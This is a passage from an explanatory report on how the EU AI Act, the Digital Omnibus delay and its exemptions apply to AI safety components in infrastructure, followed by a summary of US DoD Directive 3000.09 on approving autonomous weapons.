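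The European Commission also wants assessors to consider whether another system could prevent the harm. If simple relief valves limited the pressure and an independent pump started whenever it fell too low, the company could argue that the AI was not a safety component. This gives companies a reason to install simple guards like those that protect reactors and cars, which is good as long as somebody tests them.

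The emphasis on direct harm excludes some systems that could affect safety indirectly. One of the European Commission's examples is an AI system that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid. The Commission accepts that the system's errors could affect the grid's stability, but does not consider it high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. The nuclear regulators' example of a turbine shows how an indirect effect can still make an accident more likely.

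The guidelines were apparently still a draft in late November 2026. The European Commission notes that even a final version would not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

If the controller is high-risk, its provider must:

- assess and reduce its risks, and use suitable training and test data;
- write technical documentation and instructions, and make the system record events automatically;
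- design it so that people can oversee it, and meet Article 15;
- run a quality management system, register the controller and monitor its performance after sale.

The Act lets providers of the infrastructure systems listed in Annex III check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. An aircraft maker could not approve its own flight controls this way, although a failure in a city's water supply can also harm many people.

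The water company must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the controller, watch how it performs and keep its records for at least six months. If the company notices a serious incident, it must tell the provider and the authorities. If the company trains the controller itself, it is also the provider and has both sets of duties.

These duties start on 2 December 2027 for new models of controller. If the first unit of a model went on sale or into service before that date, companies can keep using the controller, and the manufacturer can keep selling it, without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Controllers intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether retraining on new data would count as a significant change. If it did, a company might put off a useful update to keep its exemption, much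 as medical device manufacturers may avoid changes that need a new application.

### Is the delay justified?

Industry's best argument is that companies should not have to meet requirements before anyone has explained how to test for them. A small manufacturer might pay consultants to interpret "as resilient as possible", then have to repeat its tests when the standard is published. Many national authorities and assessment bodies were not ready either. The Omnibus adopts these arguments and describes the burden on companies as heavier than expected.

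Manufacturers also object to regulating the same product twice. A medical device already needs a risk analysis, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, and a second set of documents may not make it much safer. By August 2027 the Commission must identify where product laws in Section A already give equal protection, so that it can limit the overlapping AI requirements.

Critics worry about the years without protection. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the Act. The delay is 16 months for the uses in Annex III and 12 months for products, but the exemption for older models can last much longer. A private water company that installs a controller in November 2027 and keeps it for 15 years could run it until 2042 without meeting Article 15. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to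 sell one unit of an untested model just before the deadline.

Other laws would still cover much of this AI during the delay. Medical devices and lifts must still meet their own safety laws, and the delay hardly affects aviation. It leaves the widest gap in infrastructure, where fewer other rules deal with learned software. A short delay is reasonable while the standards are missing, but it would have been fairer to give older models in critical infrastructure a final deadline, as the law does for public authorities.

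The dates are now fixed. The Commission first proposed linking them to the arrival of standards, but the final law contains no such link, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so companies should not count on another extension. If the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027.

### What the Act excludes

The Act does not cover AI that people use only for private purposes, systems developed solely for scientific research, or AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company later sells a military system for civilian use, the Act applies to that use.

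Annex III lists electricity supply, but the European Commission considers safety components in nuclear energy production to be outside the list because separate treaties and laws govern them. National nuclear regulators therefore have to decide what proof to demand.

### How the US military approves autonomous weapons

Armed forces set their own requirements for weapons that use AI. The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Either kind may use AI or conventional software.

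The directive requires realistic tests of whether a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. Developers must also look for unexpected behaviour and, if they later change the weapon, retest it to make sure its safety features still work. A weapon that cannot keep to the time and area its commander intended must stop the attack or request further input from its operator. These requirements are more specific about attackers than Article 15 but, like it, set no maximum failure rate.

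Senior officials review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, as Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* describes. Three of them, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it each time. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023.

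It requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The word "appropriate" is as vague here as in Article 15. An operator with three seconds to approve a target may formally exercise judgment without being able to check anything.

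CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets has itself become a weapon system, and that the definition of autonomous weapons should include it. This would close a gap, because such software can determine whom a missile hits even when a person presses the button. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions instead.

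A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new version appears to be public as of late November, so the 2023 requirements seem to still apply.
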